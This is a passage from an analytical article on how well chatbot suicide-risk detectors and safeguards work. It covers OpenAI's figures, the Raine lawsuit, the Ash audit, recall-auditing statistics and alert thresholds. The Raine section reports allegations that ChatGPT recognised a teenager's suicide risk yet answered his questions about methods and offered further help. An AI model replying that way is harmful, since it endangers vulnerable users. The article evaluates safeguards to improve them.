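OpenAI also estimates that, in live conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of model replies that did not fully comply with its rules fell by 65% as it introduced a new version of GPT-5 and other safeguards. The baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025.

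As with the clinicians' ratings, OpenAI does not give the rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how many bad replies remained. "Not fully compliant" could also cover anything from a missing helpline number to dangerous information, and the rate could have fallen much more for minor faults than for serious ones.

#### Disclosures that the measurement misses

To calculate the rate, OpenAI first has to find conversations that show suicide risk. Any it misses are left out of both the earlier and later rates. The 65% fall therefore applies only to the conversations it found, and the fall across all conversations that show suicide risk could be smaller or larger.

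The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. In this example, OpenAI's system finds 700 of 1,000 conversations that involve risk, mostly those with explicit statements. In the other 300, users disclose their thoughts indirectly, and the model often fails to notice.

| | Found | Missed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| With a non-compliant reply, before | 140 | 150 | 290 |
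| With a non-compliant reply, after | 49 | 150 | 199 |
| Fall | 65% | 0% | 31% |

The company would correctly report that failures fell by 65% in the conversations it could measure, but the fall across all conversations was less than half as large. The difference is large because the missed conversations, though only 30% of the total, contained more than half of the earlier failures.

Replies may be worse in the conversations that the measurement misses, because OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. These detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describe sensitive conversations and the replies it wants. If a guide left out some indirect way of expressing suicidal thoughts, the model might not learn to respond to it and the measurement might not count the failure.

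But a chatbot may still reply well when a detector misses a disclosure. In the Ash audit, the chatbot gave crisis resources in nearly all the conversations where researchers confirmed that the detector had missed the risk. OpenAI had also revised its rules to make the model more sensitive to indirect signs of suicide risk. If that worked, replies to missed disclosures may have improved too, perhaps by more than 65%.

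#### False alarms and changes in what OpenAI counts

False alarms affect the 65% fall less than they affect the prevalence estimates. If half of the measured conversations were harmless and always got a compliant reply, they would halve the non-compliance rate both before and after the update, so the percentage fall would stay the same.

This does not hold if the mix of conversations changes. Suppose 10% of replies in 1,000 conversations are non-compliant, and a broader definition then adds 1,000 milder conversations with a non-compliance rate of 1%. The combined rate would be 5.5%, which is 45% lower even though the model has not improved. OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its measurement tools change. It does not say whether it kept those tools fixed between August and October.

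Giving both versions of the model the same stored conversations would avoid this problem. OpenAI does something similar in its tests on difficult conversations, where non-compliant replies fell by 61%. That drop is similar to the one reported for live traffic, which makes a large improvement there more believable. But the tests rely on the same taxonomies, so they could miss the same failures.

Even if the 65% is accurate, it does not show how much of the improvement came from retraining the model rather than from other changes, such as expanding access to crisis hotlines and transferring some sensitive conversations to safer models.

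### Raine v. OpenAI

Court filings sometimes show how a safeguard worked for one person, which averages over millions of conversations can't. However, each side chooses what to include, and a case that reaches court is not typical. Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, contains unusually detailed figures about their son Adam's use of ChatGPT, and their *First Amended Complaint* repeats them. The figures are allegations that the parents have not yet had to prove at trial.

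#### The claim of 99.8% accuracy

The parents allege that, according to OpenAI's documentation, its Moderation API can detect self-harm content "with up to 99.8% accuracy". The API is free and scores text and images for several kinds of harmful content. The complaint does not identify the document. The figure appears in neither the company's launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), nor a later technical description, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

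Both documents report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead of accuracy. In the technical description, the scores on text are 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for a stated intent to self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores can't be converted into accuracy, but none is close to 1, the perfect score.

Even if the 99.8% accuracy is genuine, it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test messages were risk-bearing. If half were, the detector's recall would be at least 99.6%. If only 0.05% were, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages, a detector that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 99.95%.

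In a million messages at that prevalence, 500 are risk-bearing, and an accuracy of 99.8% means 2,000 errors. The detector could find all 500 and raise 2,000 false alarms, or miss all 500 and raise 1,500. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%. The parents use the accuracy figure to argue that OpenAI could recognise their son's crisis, but the flags on his own conversations are much better evidence.

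#### Flags without an intervention

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when Adam died.

It is unclear how the parents obtained these scores. The parents describe the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but the same numbers appear in the original complaint, before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence. Anyone with a copy of the conversations could have produced similar scores by running the text through the public API. If that is what happened, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what its live systems recorded at the time.

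The 377 flags also aren't enough to calculate the detector's recall, because the complaint doesn't give the number of messages the detector should have flagged. Some of the flagged messages may have been ChatGPT's own. The parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and the moderation model checks for encouragement of self-harm as well as statements of intent.

Still, so many flags on one user are far stronger evidence than a single flag. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a week would get about one false alarm a week. If errors were independent, getting 20 would be practically impossible. A novelist writing about suicide could get 20 because the same subject would trigger the detector repeatedly, but a human reviewer could usually recognise this from the conversation.

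Low precision is a good reason not to interrupt every user after one flag, but a much weaker reason to do nothing after 20 flags in a week. The parents allege that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis, and they point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text.

If OpenAI never stopped any of Adam's conversations, as they allege, a more sensitive detector would have added flags without changing what followed them.

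#### The image that scored 0%

The parents also describe a different failure, a miss by the detector. Shortly before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph that showed preparations for suicide, and the Moderation API allegedly scored it 0% for self-harm. A lower threshold would not have helped, because a threshold low enough to catch a score of 0% would flag everything.

An image can be hard to interpret without the conversation around it, since an ordinary object may be dangerous only because of what the user has said. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the model can assess an image alone or together with text. The complaint does not specify whether the 0% refers to the image alone or to the image with text. OpenAI's technical description gives self-harm scores only for text, so it doesn't resolve this.

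The complaint alleges that the conversational model recognised the risk that the detector had missed and still gave a harmful reply. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged what Adam was asking, but it answered his questions and offered further help.

The parents argue that OpenAI's tests could not have revealed such failures. They allege that the company tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, on single prompts, and that the model scored 100% on those about self-harm instructions.

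#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. This does not contradict the parents' figures. They acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but allege that it did so while also giving him dangerous information. OpenAI could therefore count a reply as a referral while the parents count the same reply as harmful.

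Neither side's count can be turned into a rate. The 100 referrals could have answered most of Adam's disclosures of suicidal thoughts if he made 120, but no more than a tenth if he made 1,000. To judge how well the safeguard worked, a court would need to know how many of his messages called for a referral, how many got one, and what else the replies contained.

#### The state of the case

In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others against OpenAI for joint handling. Matthew Raine opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 cases until a new judge was assigned. During the pause, neither side could ask the court to force the other to hand over evidence, which might have included OpenAI's records of the flags.

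Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the combined cases. In August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December there were 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. The families argue that its design is defective because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The cases were still pending in December 2026.

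## An audit of real conversations and the problem of unseen misses

Recall is harder to estimate than precision in live use because the detector's misses are among the unflagged messages. Nobody normally reads those messages, and they may outnumber the flagged ones by a hundred to one.

Reading more flagged messages doesn't show how many people a detector has missed. Two services could have exactly the same flagged messages even if one detector has missed nobody and the other has missed thousands of people. A reviewer who read every flagged message on both services would see no difference. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, in general, labels for the flagged items alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses, so an auditor also has to read some unflagged messages.

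### When reviewers find no misses

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 messages and its detector flags 10,000. Clinicians read a random 1,000 of the flagged messages and find risk in 40, so precision is about 4% and the flagged messages contain about 400 true cases. The clinicians then read a random 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages and find no risk in any.

It is tempting to conclude that recall is close to 100%. But if a share p of the unflagged messages is risk-bearing, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 5,000, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. The result makes larger shares unlikely, but it is compatible with any smaller one. This is the rule of three:

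upper 95% limit = 3 / number of items read

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no recorded complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

In the example, 0.06% of the unflagged messages is 594 messages. If the detector missed that many, its recall is 400 / (400 + 594), or 40%, but the audit results are also consistent with no misses and a recall of 100%. The real range is wider because the 400 is also an estimate. Finding 40 cases in 1,000 flagged messages is consistent with a total of 290 to 540 flagged cases, and a total of 290 would lower the minimum recall to 33%.

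A detector with a recall of 80% would have missed 100 messages here, and a random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would contain none of them about 60% of the time. The estimate also depends heavily on chance, because each miss in the sample would represent 198 among all the unflagged messages. Finding one miss instead of none would lower the estimated recall from 100% to 67%.

The table shows how many unflagged messages clinicians would have to read, without finding any risk, to establish a given minimum recall. The calculation treats the 400 true cases as known.

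| Minimum recall | Most misses allowed | Unflagged messages to read |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 7,400 |
| 80% | 100 | 29,700 |
| 90% | 44 | 66,800 |
| 95% | 21 | 141,000 |

Auditing a detector that does miss some people would take even more reading, since the clinicians would probably find a few of its misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit able to rule out m misses among N unflagged items must read a number of them proportional to N / m. This is true even if the auditor labels every flagged item and chooses what to read next based on what they have found so far.

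Lawyers had this problem before chatbot companies did, because software often selects the documents that a legal team reads before a trial. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. For 990,000 unflagged messages, that margin is 19,800 messages, about 50 times the number of cases the detector found. Even if clinicians read 2,399 of the unflagged messages and found no risk, recall could be as low as 24%.

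*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that sellers of eDiscovery software have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can measure recall. Webber (2012) writes in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that single estimates of recall are least reliable when the unread part of a collection is large and contains few relevant documents. Both conditions hold when searching chatbot conversations for messages about suicide.

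Reviewers' mistakes make the estimate worse. If clinicians marked one harmless message in 1,000 as risk-bearing, they would wrongly count five misses in the sample of 5,000. Scaled up to the full set, those five would become 990, and a detector that had missed nobody would appear to have a recall of 29%. A second reader should check every message marked as a miss.

### Sampling by detector score

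Most unflagged messages are about homework, recipes or code, and a detector gives them very low scores. Its misses are more likely to have scores just below the threshold. An auditor can therefore divide the unflagged messages into bands by score (strata), read a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and weight each band's result by its size. This is stratified sampling. The estimated share of misses is:

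share of misses = sum over all bands of [band's share of the messages × share of misses in the band's sample]

The table shows how the same 5,000 readings might be divided, with invented results.

| Detector score | Unflagged messages | Read | Found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 80 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 890,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

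Each message read in the top band represents 10 messages, and each one read in the bottom band represents 356. With these weights, the estimate is 80 misses, which gives a recall of 400 / 480, or 83%. Without them, the eight misses found in the 5,000 messages read would give an estimate of 1,584 misses and a recall of 20%.

Finding eight cases in 1,000 is compatible with 35 to 157 misses in the top band. If the two lower bands contain practically no cases, that puts recall between 72% and 92%, a much narrower range than the 40% to 100% from the simple random sample.

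That narrower range depends on trusting the detector's low scores. By the rule of three, the 2,500 readings in the bottom band allow for up to 1,068 misses there, which would put recall at only 26%. An auditor who assumes nothing about the scores would therefore do better with a random sample, which would put more of the readings in the band that contains most of the messages. This agrees with the theorem on how much reading an audit requires, which covers the worst case, where the misses could be anywhere.

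Some misses get very low scores, like the 0% that OpenAI's moderation model allegedly gave Adam Raine's photograph. Slang, private codes and indirect hints can also score low because the detector doesn't recognise them. Stratifying by the detector's own score works well for borderline misses but badly for these low-scoring ones.

Using a different model to sort the unflagged messages can help, since it may recognise language that the detector doesn't. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on online comments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which the researchers argue should mean precision and recall. In their example, a keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of toxic comments.

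To estimate what the filter had missed, they sorted the remaining comments into bands with a separately trained classifier. They then read a small pilot sample from each band to decide where further reading would be most useful. The best versions of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor sorting model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people label a random sample from every band.

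*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain on a different task, which was to find paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. Reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

Both tests involved things much more common than disclosures of suicidal thoughts. About 4% of the comments that the keyword filter left up were toxic. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would require labeling 95,941 randomly chosen items. If the detector in the example had missed 100 of its 990,000 unflagged messages, estimating that share with the same precision would require reading about 485,000 of the unflagged messages, nearly half. Even half that much reading would be far more than any team of clinicians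 could do.

### The Ash audit

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues published an audit of 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Ash. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and the users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The first stage of Ash's detector is tuned for recall and the second for precision. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of risk-bearing conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and of those, the second confirms 90% of the risk-bearing ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The detector would have a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%. If 1% of conversations were risk-bearing, the second stage would raise precision from 17% to 78%. But the second stage can't recover conversations that the first missed, so adding it can only lower recall.

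To look for misses, the researchers ran a separate language model, the LLM judge, four times on every conversation. When the judge flagged risk in a conversation and the detector had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. The psychologists recorded whether the conversation was risk-bearing and whether Ash had given crisis resources.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
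| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the detector | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as risk-bearing | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Left without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

The researchers tightened the rule for December because the September rule had sent the psychologists more false alarms than they could keep reading. The share of reviewed conversations that the psychologists confirmed rose from 16% to 51%, but nobody read the December conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. The fall from three failures to none is therefore weak evidence that Ash improved. Even if the rule had stayed the same, chance could explain the fall. If three failures were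 distributed at random among the 80 confirmed cases, all three would be in the September batch about one time in six.

#### Three failures out of how many?

The audit's failure rate depends heavily on what the three failures are divided by.

| Denominator | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Known or presumed risk-bearing conversations | 536 | 0.56% |
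| Conversations read by psychologists | 344 | 0.87% |
| Confirmed cases that the detector missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The lowest rate has the same weakness as accuracy. If 1% of conversations were risk-bearing, a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in only 1% of them.

The judge flagged 800 conversations, including 264 that the psychologists read and found harmless. The other 536 are the 80 confirmed cases and the 456 conversations that the detector had also flagged. No psychologist checked the 456, so the failure rate is 3 in 536 only if all of them really involved risk. If some didn't, the rate is higher. The 456 also count as successes because of the detector's banner, whether or not the chatbot's own reply was good.

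A later version of the paper gives the rate as 3 in 800 among conversations that the judge flagged and the detector missed, but only 344 conversations fit that description. The paper's stated main measure is the share of confirmed risk-bearing conversations in which neither the banner nor the model provided crisis resources. The psychologists confirmed risk in only 80 conversations, so the rate by that measure is 3 in 80, or 3.75%.

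The 3.75% rate is narrower than the others because it measures only how often the conversational model also fails when the detector has missed a risk. With 80 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. It would be unfair to treat 3.75% as the failure rate of the whole safeguard, because it leaves out every case the detector caught.

#### What the judge did not flag

In the January version, the psychologists read no conversations that the judge had cleared. If the judge and the detector both missed a disclosure, it could not appear in any row of the table. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count of missed cases a lower bound.

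The two systems may fairly often miss the same cases, because both rely on language models to identify risk. The judge had some advantages, including access to the complete conversation and summaries of the user's earlier sessions. But its instructions seem better suited to a live detector than to an audit. They describe false positives as "deeply harmful" because a person who isn't suicidal may find a flag distressing. In an audit of old conversations, a false alarm only takes up a psychologist's time, so the judge could have flagged many more conversations if the psychologists had had more time to review them.

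The instructions also define risk more narrowly than many studies of online posts do. For example, they exclude self-harm urges that a user is resisting with coping strategies and, in most cases, passive thoughts of death in users who firmly deny any intent and are engaged in getting help. Counting every expression of suicidal thoughts would produce more misses than the audit found.

The published instructions also tell the judge that the detector hadn't flagged the conversation. This was untrue for at least 456 conversations, and it may have made the judge less likely to identify risk in them.

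#### The random sample of 600

In the later version of the paper, clinicians addressed the main gap by reading 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing the judge's or the detector's results. They found risk in six. The judge had flagged all six at the December threshold, along with five of the other 594, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

This is the right kind of check because it could have revealed a miss shared by both systems. But with only six cases, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%, both for the judge's recall and for the share of risk-bearing conversations in which Ash gives crisis resources.

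The paper summarises the result as zero failures in 600, with an upper limit of 0.5% by the rule of three. That limit is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of those were risk-bearing, so failures in 0.5% of all conversations would be failures in half of the risk-bearing ones. A reader could easily misread the result as showing that Ash helps at least 99.5% of users at risk. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn about this confusion with the same numbers. If 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the total, recall is only known to be at least 50%. Stamatis and colleagues also say that their limit is not an estimate of recall.

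The six cases in the sample of 600 suggest about 200 in the full 20,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 75 to 430. The audit's total of 536 known or presumed cases is well above that range, but it includes 456 conversations that no psychologist checked. If the two groups of clinicians applied the same definition, as the paper says they did, many of those 456 were probably harmless.

The detector's recall depends heavily on how many of the 456 were risk-bearing. If all of them were, it caught 456 of 536 cases, a recall of 85%. If there were only about 200 cases in total, the 80 confirmed misses would limit recall to at most 60%. With 430 cases, the limit would be 81%. Having psychologists read a random 100 of the 456 would resolve much of this uncertainty at little cost.

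The safeguard as a whole appears to perform better than its detector alone. Three known failures in 200 cases would be a failure rate of 1.5%, though any failures that nobody found would raise it.

#### What the audit establishes

The 77 confirmed cases in which Ash gave crisis resources came from real users rather than scripts, so they are good evidence that the conversational model often makes up for the detector's misses. A company that measured only its detector would have counted all 80 misses as failures. The audit also shows that the detector missed at least one risk-bearing conversation in every 250, a weakness that Slingshot AI could have chosen not to disclose.

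The results may not apply to everyone who uses Ash. People who agree to share their conversations may write more openly about suicide than people who refuse, which would make their disclosures easier to recognise. The audit also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so the sample would leave out a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts in a single message, got one reply and left, even though that user might have needed help urgently.

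It also measures only whether crisis resources appeared. A reply that gave a helpline number too late, or alongside something harmful, could still count as a success. Stamatis and colleagues themselves argue that judging safety by whether a reply includes a helpline number can be misleading, because some users who mention past suicidal thoughts need a thoughtful conversation instead.

A larger random sample would reduce the uncertainty about misses. To show that the judge overlooked fewer than 20 cases among the 19,200 conversations it passed, clinicians would have to read about 2,900 of those conversations and find no missed cases. The published audit needed 944 readings, about a third as many. A company could feasibly do this, partly because risk is much more common in conversations with a mental-health chatbot than in messages to a general one.

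The company would also have to keep the audit separate from its attempts to improve the product. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the detector and the audit rule are fixed before anyone looks at the labels. If engineers retrained Ash's detector on the 80 misses, it would probably catch most of them, but the company would need a fresh sample to measure its new recall.

### Asking users directly

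Most published tests of mental-health chatbots use simulated users, so there is little to compare with the Ash audit. One study of a deployed chatbot, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, asked users about suicide risk directly. In its first phase, which recruited from a general group of users, 81 of 624 participants (13%) screened positive. In the second phase, whose participants had clinical symptoms, 133 of 650 (20.5%) did.

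Over the next 30 days, the researchers also counted disclosures in conversation and new alerts from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. These raised the number of second-phase participants with at least one alert from 133 to 172. The initial screen alone would have left out 39 people, more than a fifth of the total, though some of them may not have been at risk when they were first screened.

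Screening everyone makes it much easier to find misses. In a random sample of 600 people like those in the second phase, about 120 would screen positive, whereas six of the 600 conversations that clinicians read for Ash showed risk. Researchers could then check how many of the 120 the chatbot's detector had flagged. That fraction would not be the detector's recall for what users write, because many of the 120 might never mention suicide to the chatbot, just as most high scorers in the Weibo study had not written about it. To find the disclosures that the detector missed, clinicians would still have to read the conversations of people who screened positive but were not flagged, though this is far less reading than a random search through all conversations.

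Public collections of AI conversations could let outsiders do similar work without a company's permission. In a study published in August 2026, McBain and colleagues examined how often people discuss mental health in such collections. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they propose that future studies report crisis conversations separately from requests for clinical information and from general emotional talk. A separate count of crisis conversations would give audits a more useful denominator than a count of all mental health conversations.

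Crises would still be too rare to study easily in a public collection of messages. If 0.05% of messages showed suicide risk, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a collection of 100,000 would contain about 50 such messages. To find most of them, an outside team would have to read every message or use another detector. If it used a detector, it would also have to estimate how many messages that detector missed.

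## How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does

A company that knew its detector's precision and recall exactly would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Showing a helpline number to 100 people who aren't in danger does little harm, but sending police to their homes could do a great deal.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a user is at risk. If the company acts, there is a 1 − p chance that it has raised a false alarm. If it does nothing, there is a chance p that it has missed someone. The expected costs are:

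expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of not acting = p × cost of a miss

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which is true when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p is above 1%, which means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each correct one.

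The harm of a miss in this formula is only the harm that the action would have prevented. A banner that few people read prevents little, so failing to show it does little harm, however serious the user's situation is. An action can also hurt someone who is at risk, and that harm has to be subtracted from the benefit. If an action does more harm than good even to people at risk, it isn't justified at any probability of risk.

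The table applies the rule to three kinds of action, with separate rows for contacting a relative and the police. The harm values are invented and are multiples of the harm from one unnecessary banner. The last column shows the likelihood ratio a flag would need to reach the threshold if 0.05% of messages were risk-bearing.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | False alarms accepted per correct alarm | Likelihood ratio needed |
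|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Human review | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 100 | 20 |
| Message to a relative | 2,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 3 | 666 |
| Police visit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,999 |

The detector from the earlier examples has a likelihood ratio of 18 and a precision of 0.9% at this prevalence. Under these assumptions, that precision is high enough to justify a banner, slightly too low to justify a review, and far too low to justify a message to a relative.

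A reviewer can act as a second test and raise the probability that a flag is correct from 0.9% to 25%. This requires a likelihood ratio of about 37, which reviewers would achieve if they confirmed 90% of the correct flags and dismissed about 97.6% of the false ones.

Precision is an average over all flags, but the rule applies to each flag separately. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags and 100 are correct, but only two of the 200 lowest-scoring flags are correct. The overall precision is 10%, well above a threshold of 2%, but those 200 flags have a precision of 1% and aren't worth acting on.

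The probability also has to be for the condition the action is meant to address. A banner is useful to anyone with suicidal thoughts, while a police visit makes sense only if someone is in immediate danger. Of a detector's flags, 95% could be for people with suicidal thoughts but only 1% for people in immediate danger.

### Banners

Anthropic's banner in Claude's app, for example, has a low threshold and also appears for fiction about suicide. It offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for the user's country. Anthropic gets these from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

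Showing the banner in response to fiction is reasonable if it barely inconveniences novelists, because some people who write about a suicidal character are also writing about themselves, and a classifier can't easily distinguish them from those who aren't. But the same flags would be a poor basis for contacting anyone's family. Anthropic's post gives no precision or recall for the classifier behind the banner, so outsiders can't tell how many banners go to people with no suicidal thoughts or how many people with suicidal thoughts never see one.

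A referral does more harm if it ends the conversation. According to the Partnership on AI primer by Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy in early 2026 was that when a prompt had a high probability of self-harm, Gemini would redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. A student asking about a novel would get no answer, and a person in crisis might lose the only conversation they were willing to have. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful. This kind of referral therefore needs a higher threshold than a banner above an open conversation, because its false alarms do more harm and its correct alarms may help less.

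A California bill, AB 1988, would have required companies to pause some chatbot conversations. After detecting a first "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would warn the user and show contact details for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the American national helpline, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026). After a second within 72 hours, it would stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The board's staff recommended supporting the bill. It passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where the last scheduled hearing was cancelled in June 2026 at the request of the bill's author, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026).

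Waiting for a second flag would prevent many false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user with no suicidal thoughts sends 150 messages in 72 hours. If errors are independent, the user has a 14% chance of getting the warning but only a 1% chance of a pause. Waiting would help a novelist writing about suicide much less, because the novelist's false alarms would not be independent.

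### Human review and alerts to families

OpenAI has two systems for alerting someone else to a user's distress. OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the announcement of its parental controls, describes alerts for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. When software detects possible self-harm risk, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out.

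OpenAI expects some of these alerts to be wrong, and says it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Its footnote about measuring suicidal conversations describes a similar trade-off, but these false alarms go to families instead of being counted in an estimate.

Review also takes time. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect a notification hours after a conversation was flagged.

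Too many false alarms make flags wait longer for review, and could make OpenAI's one-hour target for Trusted Contact reviews impossible to meet. If a team can review 60 flags an hour but receives 66, the backlog grows by six flags an hour, and after ten hours a new flag waits an hour for review. One more false alarm therefore does little harm when reviewers have spare time, but much more when it delays their response to someone in danger. Tired reviewers may also start to dismiss flags too quickly, which would lower the recall of the whole system.

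OpenAI's Trusted Contact can notify a friend or relative, but its design reduces the harm of a false alarm. The contact has to accept the role, and the user can remove them at any time. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and gets no details or transcripts from the chat. A mistaken notification might lead to an awkward conversation with the user, but it wouldn't reveal what the user had written.

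A false alarm still affects the user even when reviewers dismiss it. Before any reviewer looks at the case, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. This gives the user a chance to reach out first, which may be the best outcome. But users flagged by mistake also get the warning, so the reviewers' precision accounts only for the false alarms that reach friends and relatives.

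Alerts to parents can do both more good and more harm. Teenagers are often less able to get help by themselves, so a correct alert may prevent more harm. But an alert may also hurt a teenager who is afraid of a parent, or who hasn't told their family about something that came up in the conversation, such as their sexuality. OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager's safety. In July 2026, it extended the alerts to other situations, including cases where it bans a linked account for violent activity, and said the alerts weren't intended for fiction, gaming or general anger.

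Neither announcement gives the number of alerts sent, the share that reviewers confirmed, or what happened to the users afterwards. Without this information, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its alerts meet any threshold.

### Police and schools

Since 2017, Facebook has used software to look for posts that suggest suicide risk and send them to reviewers, who can alert emergency services, which can lead to police contact. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, or how many the visits helped or harmed.

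Some of the few available figures on false alarms come from schools. Many American school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported on records from the district in Lawrence, Kansas, where a product called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

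If the officials were right, precision was a little over a third, which is high for something rare. With the invented costs above, that would justify a message to a parent but not a police visit. However, the figure covers every kind of incident, so precision for suicide risk alone could be higher or lower.

The Associated Press also reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric examination, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, and the examination may have saved their lives. Hospitalising a pupil who wasn't in serious danger against their will is a far more serious error than giving them an unnecessary talk with a school counsellor. We can't tell from the number of hospitalisations how many pupils were in each group.

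In a 2023 report on this kind of software, RAND researchers found little evidence about how accurate the programs were or whether their benefits exceeded their harms. School staff told the researchers that the programs had identified at-risk pupils whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but staff are more likely to know about a pupil whom an alert helped than about one who stopped writing honestly after a false alarm.

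Chatbot companies have been more reluctant to involve the police. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring these cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

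### Can a missed death outweigh any number of false alarms?

Many people feel that preventing a death can justify many false alarms, because a false alarm is usually over in a few minutes or days and a death is permanent. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin defended her bill, AB 1988, by saying that "every minute matters" when someone signals that they may harm themselves or others.

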